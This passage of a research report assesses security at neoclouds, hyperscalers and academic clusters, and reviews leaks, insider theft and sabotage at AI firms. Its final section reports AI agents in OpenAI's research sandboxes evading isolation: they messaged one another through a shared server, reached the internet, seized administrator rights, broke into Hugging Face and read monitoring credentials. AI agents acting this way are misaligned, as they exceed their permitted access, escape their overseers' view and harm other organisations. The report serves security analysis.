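| Containers in separate virtual machines | Hardware, hypervisor and networks | The customer's own virtual machine, and its neighbors only if the hypervisor fails too |
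| Bare metal | Networks, management systems and machines that pass from one customer to the next | Other customers, if the network keys or the cleaning of machines fails |
| Bare metal with read-only access for the operator | The same as ordinary bare metal | The same, except that a stolen operator account can't be used to change the customer's software |

Slow patching increases the risk for clusters with only one barrier between customers. Only a handful of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested had an automated system for tracking security bulletins, and most of the others patched monthly or less often. If flaws become public evenly through the month, a provider that patches monthly is exposed to each one for about 15 days on average. During that time, a cluster with a single barrier may have no working barrier. Nvidia offers providers early, confidential notice of flaws so they can have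 patches ready when the flaws are announced, and SemiAnalysis recommends that neoclouds join the program.

### Results at the better-rated providers

SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* explains that the tiers, from Platinum down to Underperforming, rank providers against one another. Security is one of ten criteria, along with others such as price, storage and availability. A high ClusterMAX rating therefore doesn't show that a provider is secure, and some providers would still earn Gold if the whole industry had weak security.

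Microsoft's Azure, which has a Gold rating, had mixed results. In one comparison, it passed all four version checks, while an unnamed Bronze provider failed all four. The Bronze provider's version of Docker, a common container program, had a flaw that could let a malicious container take over the machine. But Azure's Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum in both the Slurm and Kubernetes environments that SemiAnalysis tested. SemiAnalysis updates its minimum versions daily, so a provider can fail a check soon after a new bulletin appears. Azure's outdated driver is therefore a much smaller lapse than two-year-old software across a cluster, but it shows that a hyperscaler can miss a basic requirement.

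CoreWeave, a neocloud, did better overall. In a September 2026 press release, it said it was the only provider to earn Platinum in all three rounds. The findings quoted in the release are about reliability and performance, so they don't show how well CoreWeave would resist an attacker. CoreWeave also states that each machine in its Kubernetes service has only one customer at a time.

CoreWeave used to isolate customers from each other less strictly. According to vCluster, its older service put different customers' containers on the same machines, a design SemiAnalysis criticized in March 2025. CoreWeave spent years building a replacement. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* puts CoreWeave's prices for managed clusters about 10–15% above those of direct competitors and close to those of the hyperscalers. A customer who chooses a provider mainly on price may therefore get weaker isolation.

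Hyperscalers do have an advantage in finding their own flaws. Azure and Google pay outside researchers six-figure sums for reporting the most serious ones, whereas Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for such reports. But large companies still make mistakes in keeping customers' data separate. Cloudflare, a major internet infrastructure company, had a fault that let one paying customer read up to 60 kilobytes of data left on disk by another's container, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare Containers vulnerability allowed data leakage*. The affected services are not GPU clusters, but they do run code for AI agents. Cloudflare fixed the fault and found no sign that an attacker had used it.

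Some prominent customers share SemiAnalysis's low opinion of neoclouds. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said in November 2026 that he had found only one neocloud secure enough to consider for his customers' work. He added that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds*. Wendell didn't name the exception, but the neocloud Nebius had already disclosed that Databricks chose it after a rigorous evaluation.

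In September, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity" and that rogue AI agents would try to take one over to run more copies of themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* Because these agents would be seeking computing power, even a neocloud that holds no valuable weights could be a target. Sutskever offered no test results, while Wendell was at least describing providers he had considered using.

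### What internet scans found

The security company Lava looked for exposed GPU servers without renting any. In four scans between March and May 2026, it found more than 2,000 servers on which anyone could read the output of an Nvidia monitoring tool, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The servers reported more than 12,000 GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organizations. The output showed what hardware each server had and how busy it was. On hundreds of the servers, a stranger could also have crashed the tool and perhaps slowed a training job, which threatens availability rather than the secrecy of the weights.

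A second monitoring tool revealed details of the fast network hardware on 12,096 servers. Some of these servers also exposed the exact version of their operating system, which would help an attacker identify known flaws to try.

Customers had caused many of these exposures. The largest group was at the neocloud Voltage Park, which confirmed that customers had set up all 71 of the exposed GPU monitors there and most of the 672 exposed copies of the second tool. Even a careful provider can therefore host badly protected machines. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's chief technology officer blames haste on both sides, with providers adding machines faster than they can secure them and customers often not knowing what they are exposing.

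The exposed GPUs average about 40 per organization, and all 12,000 together equal about 5% of the number in Colossus 1. The scan is good evidence of carelessness at small and medium-sized installations, but it provides little evidence about clusters large enough to train a frontier model.

In July Lava also reported 36,872 server management controllers reachable from the internet. Almost 25,000 of them sent data derived from a password before login (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). A server with eight GPUs could recover one common type of default password from this data in about an hour. Lava confirmed this on two systems at a US GPU provider that permitted such tests, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone On The Internet*.

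An intruder who controls a management controller can operate beneath the operating system, where many security tools can't detect them. Nvidia's security researchers found 18 flaws in controller software used in data centers and built nine working attacks. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that an attacker could use one compromised controller to gain lasting, hidden access to a fleet of machines.

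Lava scanned servers of every kind, including ordinary company machines, and reported counts rather than rates. BTW Media points out that the results can't show what share of any manufacturer's installed machines is exposed. The results also can't show whether neoclouds are worse than other operators. They do support one of SemiAnalysis's claims, that operators often neglect basic, well-known precautions.

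No comparable public record exists for the hyperscalers, partly because cloud companies decide what to disclose. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 policy brief, finds that efforts to report and repair cloud flaws are fragmented and voluntary, and that providers work without public accountability. A provider may therefore have few published flaws because it is secure or because it doesn't disclose them.

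### Frontier labs as customers

Frontier labs rent from the same industry. Meta has a five-year, $12 billion agreement with Nebius, and Microsoft has a $9.7 billion agreement with the neocloud IREN, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model developers are its customers.

Anthropic's share-offering prospectus gives the largest sums. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX, paying about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* also reports a commitment of at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than three times the yearly average of its minimum commitment to Amazon.

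Frontier labs rent clusters differently from SemiAnalysis's testers. Nanos and colleagues write that the labs take bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero-trust" policies and generally give the neocloud's staff only read-only access to the labs' systems. Under a zero-trust policy, a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. They don't say which labs or contracts they mean, but SemiAnalysis interviews neocloud customers for its ratings and is in a good position to know.

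Many neoclouds began with customers like these. According to Computer Weekly's *Do neoclouds mean a world where anything is possible?*, they focused on model developers who wanted huge numbers of dedicated GPUs, and paid less attention to the flexible services that traditional clouds offer. This may be why some are weak at keeping many small customers separate on shared machines.

A lab that rents whole machines avoids the container escape because no other customer is running programs on the same machine. If it also runs its own control system, it avoids the worst case in the SemiAnalysis tests. It still depends on the provider for the network keys, the management controllers, the physical security of the building and the cleaning of machines that other customers have used.

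Network cards make the cleaning harder. Many neoclouds use Nvidia's BlueField cards, each a small computer with its own processor and operating system. The provider uses the card to keep customers apart, so customers should not be able to control it. But Nvidia's default setting gives the server's administrator privileged access to the card, and on bare metal that administrator is usually the customer. In early checks at a handful of providers, SemiAnalysis found at least one machine on which the customer could reach the card's internal computer.

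Like server firmware, the card can carry harmful software from one customer to the next, because reinstalling the server's software doesn't reinstall the card's. Nvidia's recommended design also sends a cluster's outside traffic and storage connections through these cards. A lab that rented such a machine might send its training data or checkpoints through a card that an earlier customer had altered. SemiAnalysis found the open connection but didn't demonstrate such an attack. Providers can prevent this attack by choosing the stricter setting and reinstalling the card's software between customers.

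Large customers can insist on such precautions more easily than small ones, so two customers of the same neocloud may get very different protection. Microsoft, for example, asked IREN for a network upgrade after IREN had handed over a data hall, and IREN accepted a delay to other capacity as a result. The upgrade may have had nothing to do with security, but a startup renting eight GPUs could hardly have obtained it.

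A lab that rents an entire site, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, shares it with no other customers while the contract lasts. The lab still has to consider the owner, which in this case also develops competing models. Read-only accounts limit what the owner's staff can do through the lab's software, but not what they could do by opening a server or using its management controller. SemiAnalysis examined what one customer could do to another, so its results don't show how well a lab is protected from the site's owner.

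## Security of university and national-laboratory clusters

On an open research cluster, hundreds or thousands of people from different institutions run their own programs, so the main security concern is other users. The computing center that owns the cluster has little reason to spy on them. An AI lab that rents a whole site shares its machines with few outsiders and worries mainly about the owner. National laboratories also operate classified systems that admit only cleared staff, and one of these began running an OpenAI model in 2025.

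### A cluster for other people's code

Reuther and Prout (2024) write in *HPC Security* that every supercomputer user is a software developer, usually with little thought for security, and that the users belong to several organizations with different rules and goals. Most employees of an ordinary company, by contrast, use a limited set of approved applications and follow one employer's rules. Reuther and Prout work at the supercomputing center of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US Defense Department.

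In the access zone, one of four that NIST defines, a computing center can secure its login nodes but not the laptops people log in from. In *Assessing Risk in High Performance Computing Attacks*, Leal, Wright-Hamor and colleagues point out that the user, the user's university and the computing center each manage part of the connection and rarely coordinate. Users may also unknowingly bring in malicious code or data downloaded from the internet. Guo and colleagues recommend a second login factor, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in.

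Some centers also limit what new users can do. At MIT, new users of the campus system get about two machines each, and staff watch how their programs behave before granting more, according to *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (Shah, 2023). A second person vets each request for access.

The computing zone exists to run users' programs. Every student on a research cluster can therefore run code, which an attacker on a company's server can do only after getting past some of its defenses. This makes the most dangerous flaws those that give an ordinary user administrator privileges. *Cyber Security in the HPC World in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation by VSSAV, the computing center of the Slovak Academy of Sciences, lists nine sets of flaws and incidents that the center's staff assessed between May 20 and June 2, 2026. Most involved flaws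 of this kind in Linux.

Many systems in the storage zone encrypt the file system as a whole, which does not separate one user's data from another's. Giving each user or group its own key would separate them and also keep administrators out. Guo and colleagues strongly recommend separate keys where possible. They also note that many centers don't back up users' data by default. If someone alters the training data on such a cluster, the researcher may have no clean copy to compare it with.

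Administrators often reach the management zone through the login nodes, so an intruder who controls a login node is well placed to capture their credentials.

Research clusters also routinely send and receive huge files. Several terabytes leaving overnight can look like ordinary scientific traffic, so the caps on outgoing data that RAND recommends for model weights would be hard to impose on an open cluster.

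### Protections that slow the science

Losing one packet in 22,000 can cut the speed of a long-distance data transfer by about 90%, and a firewall that inspects the contents of every packet can cause losses on that scale. Many centers therefore put their scientific machines on a separate network with simpler filters. A monitoring system outside the data's path watches the traffic and can raise an alarm without slowing transfers.

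Scanning research clusters for malicious software is also difficult. Guo and colleagues write that most scanners suit a single computer, while a cluster can easily store a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) or more, and that a scan may slow running jobs. They conclude that the available security tools are inadequate for these systems.

Users and suppliers have not pushed hard for better security tools. At a 2022 workshop that Shah attended, an Nvidia engineer said that when he asked people in the field how much they cared about security, the answer was "absolutely none". Operators at the workshop complained that suppliers concentrate on the speed targets in their contracts. Reuther and Prout describe a vicious circle: supercomputing centers get waivers from security rules because the tools don't fit, and suppliers see no market for better tools because the centers have waivers.

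The teams are small as well. MIT had 11 engineers for three clusters, whereas RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100. In 2020, a manager, a system administrator and a research software engineer ran a cluster with 400 users at the University of Bath in England. According to Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026), Bath updated this cluster only once a year because jobs could run for a week and emptying the machine could take even longer. Annual updates leave a new flaw open for about six months on average, compared with 15 days at a neocloud that patches monthly.

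### Whether misuse is easier to spot

Research clusters have one advantage over office networks: their work is more predictable. At NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing center in California, about 6,000 people used the machines in 2014, but 13 applications accounted for half of the computing time and 50 for 80% of it. An unfamiliar program should stand out more there than on a laptop, where people switch between browsers, email and other programs. Centers can make the work even more predictable by offering web portals with a few set functions instead of a full command line.

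Between 2009 and 2013, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory trained software to recognize an application from the pattern of messages between its processors. They collected 1,681 logs of these messages from 29 scientific applications, and the software identified test programs with 95–99% accuracy. Someone who disguised a cryptocurrency miner as a climate model would have to spend computing time on the disguise. Staff would also have hours or days to investigate a long job, and could call the account holder.

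However, nobody in those experiments was trying to avoid detection. Leal and colleagues are more pessimistic, because so much research software is experimental that legitimate programs can easily look malicious. The method probably works best at a center where most people run a few standard programs, and NERSC's figures predate the boom in machine learning. The method also identifies only the type of calculation, and training on poisoned data uses the same arithmetic as training on clean data. This sort of monitoring would therefore catch the theft of computing time much more readily than tampering with a model.

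### The European intrusions of 2020

In May 2020 intruders broke into nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centers in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. WeLiveSecurity (2020) mentions further victims in China and North America. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, went offline after an attack on its login nodes, and that its operators had to replace every password and login key. In Germany, the Jülich Research Center shut down three systems and the Technical University in Dresden one, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) says that the Aachen center was unaffected,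 to the best of its staff's knowledge.

The intruders got in with stolen SSH credentials. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine, and many researchers use it with a pair of keys instead of a password. They keep the private key and put the public key on every cluster they want to use. They are supposed to protect the private key with a passphrase but can leave it blank, and a cluster's administrators cannot check whether a key has one.

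Researchers tend to have accounts on as many clusters as they can get, and their files on one cluster often list the others. Davenport, who led Bath's response, calls two of these files "the answer to a villain's prayer". His team believed that the intruders had reached Bath from other centers where Bath's users had accounts, and that they had probably first got into UK clusters through ARCHER. Intruders can therefore break into a well-run cluster because one of its users logged in to a badly run one.

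Bath's staff heard about the trouble at ARCHER late on May 11. On May 13 they concluded that the intruders had also compromised Bath's machine, and took it offline. They brought it back on May 22 without knowing which flaw the intruders had used to gain administrator rights, or whether the updated software fixed it. They had found that the intruders had made preparations, but had no evidence either way about whether they had taken anything. Davenport thinks the flaw was a zero-day, in which case faster patching would not have helped. He wrote in June 2026 that the unclassified research community still didn't know what the flaw was.

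The motive is also uncertain. Some victims found software for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. But Duo describes two apparently separate groups of attacks, one of which installed only a backdoor, a hidden way back into the machine. Davenport and others doubted that mining was the real purpose and thought it might be camouflage. Nobody has publicly shown that the intruders altered any research, but an intruder with administrator rights could have, and most of these centers would have struggled to prove that no research had been altered.

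Warnings about the incident spread slowly. Jülich told Cray's German staff, who told their British colleagues, who told ARCHER's staff, whose supplier was Cray. Bath's email system marked messages about the incident as spam. A group of British regional centers kept what it knew to itself, and Davenport thinks that universities without a connection to the group were much worse off than Bath.

### Older break-ins and the Tianjin claim

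Intruders had moved between research centers in much the same way for decades. In the mid-1980s an intruder broke into computers of the US Departments of Energy and Defense. In the mid-2000s the "Stakkato" attacks spread through American supercomputing centers, including the National Center for Atmospheric Research, while scientists were linking such centers into shared computing grids.

A much larger but unconfirmed theft may have happened in China. In February 2026 an account called FlamingChina offered to sell data allegedly taken from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies. Yee reported in CNN's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that the alleged thief claimed to have entered through a compromised remote-access service and copied 10 petabytes over about six months. The thief supposedly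 spread the transfers over many servers so that none attracted attention.

CNN could not verify any of these claims. Several experts who saw samples thought they looked genuine, and one said they were what he would expect from a supercomputing center with such varied customers. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports that others were skeptical. The researcher behind the blog NetAskari obtained several gigabytes and found login details and directory listings that suggest some kind of break-in, but thought that taking 10 petabytes would probably have required inside help. That sample is too small to confirm the claimed total, which is over a million times larger.

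If the claim is true, data left the center at about 630 megabytes a second for half a year without anyone stopping it. At that rate, a thief could copy two terabytes of model weights in under an hour.

### What studies and audits have measured

Centers rarely disclose break-ins, so these cases are a small part of the total. Shah reports that when someone at the 2022 workshop asked whether intruders had ever compromised a major US cluster, the audience laughed.

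Leal and colleagues found six publicly documented attacks and assessed them using NIST's method for rating risk. In all six, the attack spread to other organizations and the victims had to shut systems down completely. Some systems never recovered. In one case the intruders went unnoticed for six months. The researchers rated the likelihood of harm as high or very high every time, but they included only attacks that had succeeded, so their ratings can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen.

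The six cases are also a mixed group, since one is the 1980s intrusion and another seems to have been mainly an attack on ordinary US military networks. Leal and colleagues write that attackers compromised login nodes and SSH keys in all six, but the oldest case can't have involved SSH keys because SSH dates from 1995. Their main finding about login nodes still fits the better-documented cases.

In one of the few measurements over time, security incidents at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois fell from 30 a year to about two after it introduced a tool that automatically blocks computers trying to guess SSH passwords. This suggests that a modest investment can stop many routine attacks. The tool would have done less against the intruders of 2020, who already had valid credentials.

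Audits measure defenses more directly, but the detailed results usually stay private. In *Pragmatic Security Audits*, Walker, Dessouky and Stradling (2025) describe a method they developed on a new supercomputer for workloads of different security classifications. Walker and Dessouky work for the manufacturer HPE, and Stradling works for Los Alamos National Laboratory. They scan one machine of each type for known flaws, insecure settings and open network connections. In their example, 12 types of machine in three environments need 108 scans, and they report that each environment produces hundreds of findings.

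A small team cannot fix hundreds of problems at once, so Walker and colleagues rank them by averaging three scores from 1 to 10, for potential damage, ease of exploitation and closeness to ordinary users. A flaw on a login node that scores 3, 8 and 9 averages 6.7, so it is fixed before a flaw in the management system that scores 9, 4 and 2 and averages 5, even though the second could do much more damage. The number of findings is therefore a poor guide to whether an intruder could get through. The method also assumes that machines of the same type have the same configuration, so it could easily miss one that someone had tampered with.

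### Controlled and classified machines

The open clusters are a poor guide to the security of research machines that hold sensitive data. Bath banned such data from its cluster. In the United States, researchers who handle medical records or controlled unclassified information, which includes some export-controlled technical data, may have to meet further security standards. The Defense Department's supercomputing program has five centers, each with its own security center. The program's security manager told the 2022 workshop that he was trying to give the centers a common set of controls, because the Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own rules.

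Classified machines have the added protection of separate networks and cleared users. This blocks most of the routes that intruders took in 2020, since a stolen SSH key is of little use to someone who can't reach the network. Insiders remain a risk. Edward Snowden, Harold Martin and Reality Winner all had clearances and took secret material from US intelligence work. Reuther and Prout cite these cases and argue that centers can no longer rely on vetting alone and need to separate users inside the machine, so that each sees only what their work requires.

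### An OpenAI model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and make the model available to other national laboratories. OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy it together, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network, which it shares with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on its Nvidia chips, according to announcements by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and the NNSA (2025), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

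Venado must have held a copy of o3's weights to run the model. This copy was probably harder for outside attackers to reach than those on OpenAI's commercial clusters, which had to answer queries from the internet. Staff with security clearances are also a stronger defense against insider threats than most companies can arrange. But a security level would depend on details that a press announcement doesn't establish, such as who at Los Alamos could copy the weights and who held the encryption keys.

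The move did little to keep o3 secret, because OpenAI was also selling access to the model and a thief could look for a copy in a commercial data center instead of at Los Alamos. The move could matter more for the model's integrity, because someone might mislead nuclear weapons researchers by altering only the copy on Venado.

Venado runs a finished model, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model under the same conditions.

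### What these clusters could train

University clusters typically reach 0.1 to 10 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), according to Shu and colleagues. The largest campus machine in their 2025 survey, Frontera at the University of Texas, reaches 23.5 petaflops. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge reaches 1,353. These ratings measure performance on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations, so the number and type of chips better indicate what models a machine could train.

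Texas A&M University is spending $45 million on a system with 760 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Shu and colleagues expected it to be among the most powerful AI machines at North American universities.

The table gives rough training times for a smaller model, with 70 billion weights trained on two trillion tokens, and a very large one, with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens. The times are based on a common rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per weight per token, and on the assumptions that an H100 can do a million billion calculations a second at 16 bits, that training achieves 40% of this, and that one job has the whole machine.

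| System | Size in H100 equivalents | Smaller model | Very large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M's new system | 760 | 32 days | 12.5 years |
| Frontier at Oak Ridge | About 14,500 | 40 hours | 8 months |
| Meta's Prometheus | 760,000 | 46 minutes | 4.6 days |

Frontier has 37,632 AMD GPUs, each about 40% as fast as an H100 by the manufacturers' figures. In practice, large clusters lose some efficiency, and nobody would use all of Prometheus for the smaller model. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which could cut the times for the very large model severalfold.

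A leading university could train a useful language model from scratch, but not one close to the frontier. A large national-laboratory machine could in principle train a much larger model, but its operators would have to turn away other scientists for months, which is unlikely at a center that allocates computing time by peer review. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training from scratch, so even a modest campus cluster can fine-tune a model with published weights.

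The gap is also widening. Shu and colleagues estimate that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. If those rates held for five years, university capacity would slightly more than double, while industry's would grow 18-fold. The University of Texas is planning an exception, a machine called Horizon with about ten times Frontera's performance. Shu and colleagues expected Horizon in 2025 or 2026.

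## What recorded break-ins, leaks and sabotage show

Intruders mostly got into research clusters with login keys stolen from researchers. Fewer cases are publicly known at AI developers and their suppliers, and most of those involved someone who had legitimate access from the start. None of the cases below is a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights by a government or a criminal gang.

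The table sorts them by what they harmed, starting with weights and ending with service.

| Case | Who did it, and with what access | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2023 | Unknown, probably someone approved for research access | Weights of the LLaMA models spread online | The files appeared on a public forum |
| Mistral, January 2024 | An employee of an early customer that had a copy | Weights of an older model spread online | The file appeared on Hugging Face |
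| OpenAI, early 2023 | An outsider in the staff messaging system | Loss of technical secrets | A newspaper reported it in July 2024 |
| Google, 2022–2023 | An engineer who could read internal documents | Loss of secrets about chips and data centers | Google detected the copying |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Members of an online forum, one of whom worked for a contractor | Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos | Bloomberg reported it |
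| ByteDance, mid-2024 | An intern on an advertising technology team | Interference with a training project | Rumors spread, then ByteDance issued a statement |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May–July 2026 | AI agents with a shared login to an internal server | Takeover of research systems; theft of code and credentials from Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
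| Amazon, March 2026 | Iran, with no access | Regional outages | Customers lost service |

### Weights that recipients passed on

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, and Meta had no way to recall the copies. Meta had already sent the weights to many people outside the company, so the leaker didn't need to break into a Meta data center.

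Weights from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. The file was a compressed version of a model with about 70 billion weights. At 5 bits per weight, such a model takes up about 44 gigabytes, compared with 140 at the usual 16 bits. The leaked version impressed people who tried it. RAND's warning that a thief may need much less than the full file is therefore realistic.

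Meta and Mistral both gave away the weights of other models, so they had less reason to guard the leaked copies than a lab that sells access to a closed model. The leaks show that a developer who shares weights depends on every recipient's staff to keep them private, but they reveal little about the security of either company's clusters.

### Stolen secrets and borrowed access

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an outsider had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. According to the newspaper's sources, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores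 its models. That may well be right, since a messaging system and a training cluster can have very different defenses, but it rests on OpenAI's own assessment.

The Google case is better documented because it went to trial. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centers, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors said he did most of his copying between May 2022 and about April 2023, but Google did not notice uploads to a personal account until December 2023. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that he took thousands of pages on Google's AI infrastructure, including hardware blueprints and the software it uses to train large language models. This material could help a competitor build a cluster or an intruder understand Google's, but nobody could run a Google model with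 it.

The courts took almost two and a half years to decide whether Ding, a former Google engineer, stole AI trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. When police arrested him in March 2024, prosecutors charged him with four counts of trade secret theft and said he had secretly worked with two companies in China (Tucker, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024). In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

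On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). A count of state thefts of AI secrets would have included him in February 2026 but not by September. His seven theft convictions stand, so the case is still firm evidence that an insider can steal trade secrets from a company with a large security team.

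Outsiders can also use a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Members of a private online forum began using the model the day Anthropic announced this plan, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group benefited from weaknesses at two of Anthropic's suppliers. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup (Fortune, 2026).

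The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly still had access when the article appeared on April 21. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from the press before its own monitoring detected it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems.

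The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic could end its access by closing an account, which wouldn't have stopped someone with a copy of the weights. But hobbyists with one useful contact had reached a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public. Apart from that contact, they probably belonged near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers.

### A disrupted training project and damaged data centers

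ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. In October, posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had sabotaged training on a cluster of more than 8,000 H100 GPUs, out of anger over how the team shared its resources, and had cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a training project, but called the reports of damage exaggerated. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern worked on advertising technology.

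The company later sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) over alleged tampering in June and July 2024, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024). In the lawsuit, ByteDance accuses the intern of deliberately attacking its infrastructure for training large language models (Insurance Journal, 2024). That accusation is hard to reconcile with the company's October statement, unless the attack hit the infrastructure without harming the models themselves. ByteDance also had reason to reassure customers in October and to emphasize the damage in court.

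If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 8,000 of them cost about $384,000 a day, so the $1.1 million claimed would cover roughly three days. A company may claim less than it lost, but the figure is more consistent with a limited disruption than with the rumor.

The public accounts don't establish whether the intern changed what a model learned (a breach of integrity) or only made jobs fail (a loss of availability). The alleged tampering went on for weeks, and engineers may have spent part of that time looking for an ordinary bug. If ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee with ordinary access can disrupt training at a major AI company. The case provides no evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in a commercial model.

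An attacker who only wants to stop computation may not need any access. The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 caused outages but did not alter any models. A developer that loses a site can resume a training run elsewhere if it has a checkpoint stored at another site and can find enough available machines.

### How OpenAI's agents took over an internal server

The most detailed account of a compromise inside a frontier lab is OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack. In OpenAI's research environment, AI agents did tasks in isolated containers, called sandboxes, during training and testing. Many sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The agents used an internal server to install software packages, and many agents shared the same login for it.

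In May, some agents in training runs received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages through the server. The shared login allowed this, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed and did |
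|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Became administrators of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to the software's maker |
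| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| July 19–20 | Took over the cluster around the server | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its role in the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the agents before they attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert of June 27 was the best chance, because responders had already worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The agents remained administrators for about another week, until their own heavy use brought the server down, so an intruder that used the server less might have stayed longer.

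OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on July 6 and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

Over the next few days they collected login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these and flaws in the company's systems to run their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on its site. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters. They also took production credentials and copied four private code repositories.

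Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. An alert about another takeover later led OpenAI's staff to a store of stolen Hugging Face credentials. On July 20, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials and heard that they were already revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

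The takeover on July 19 went further into OpenAI's own systems. Agents based on a different model found cryptographic key material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. They took control of the surrounding cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert.

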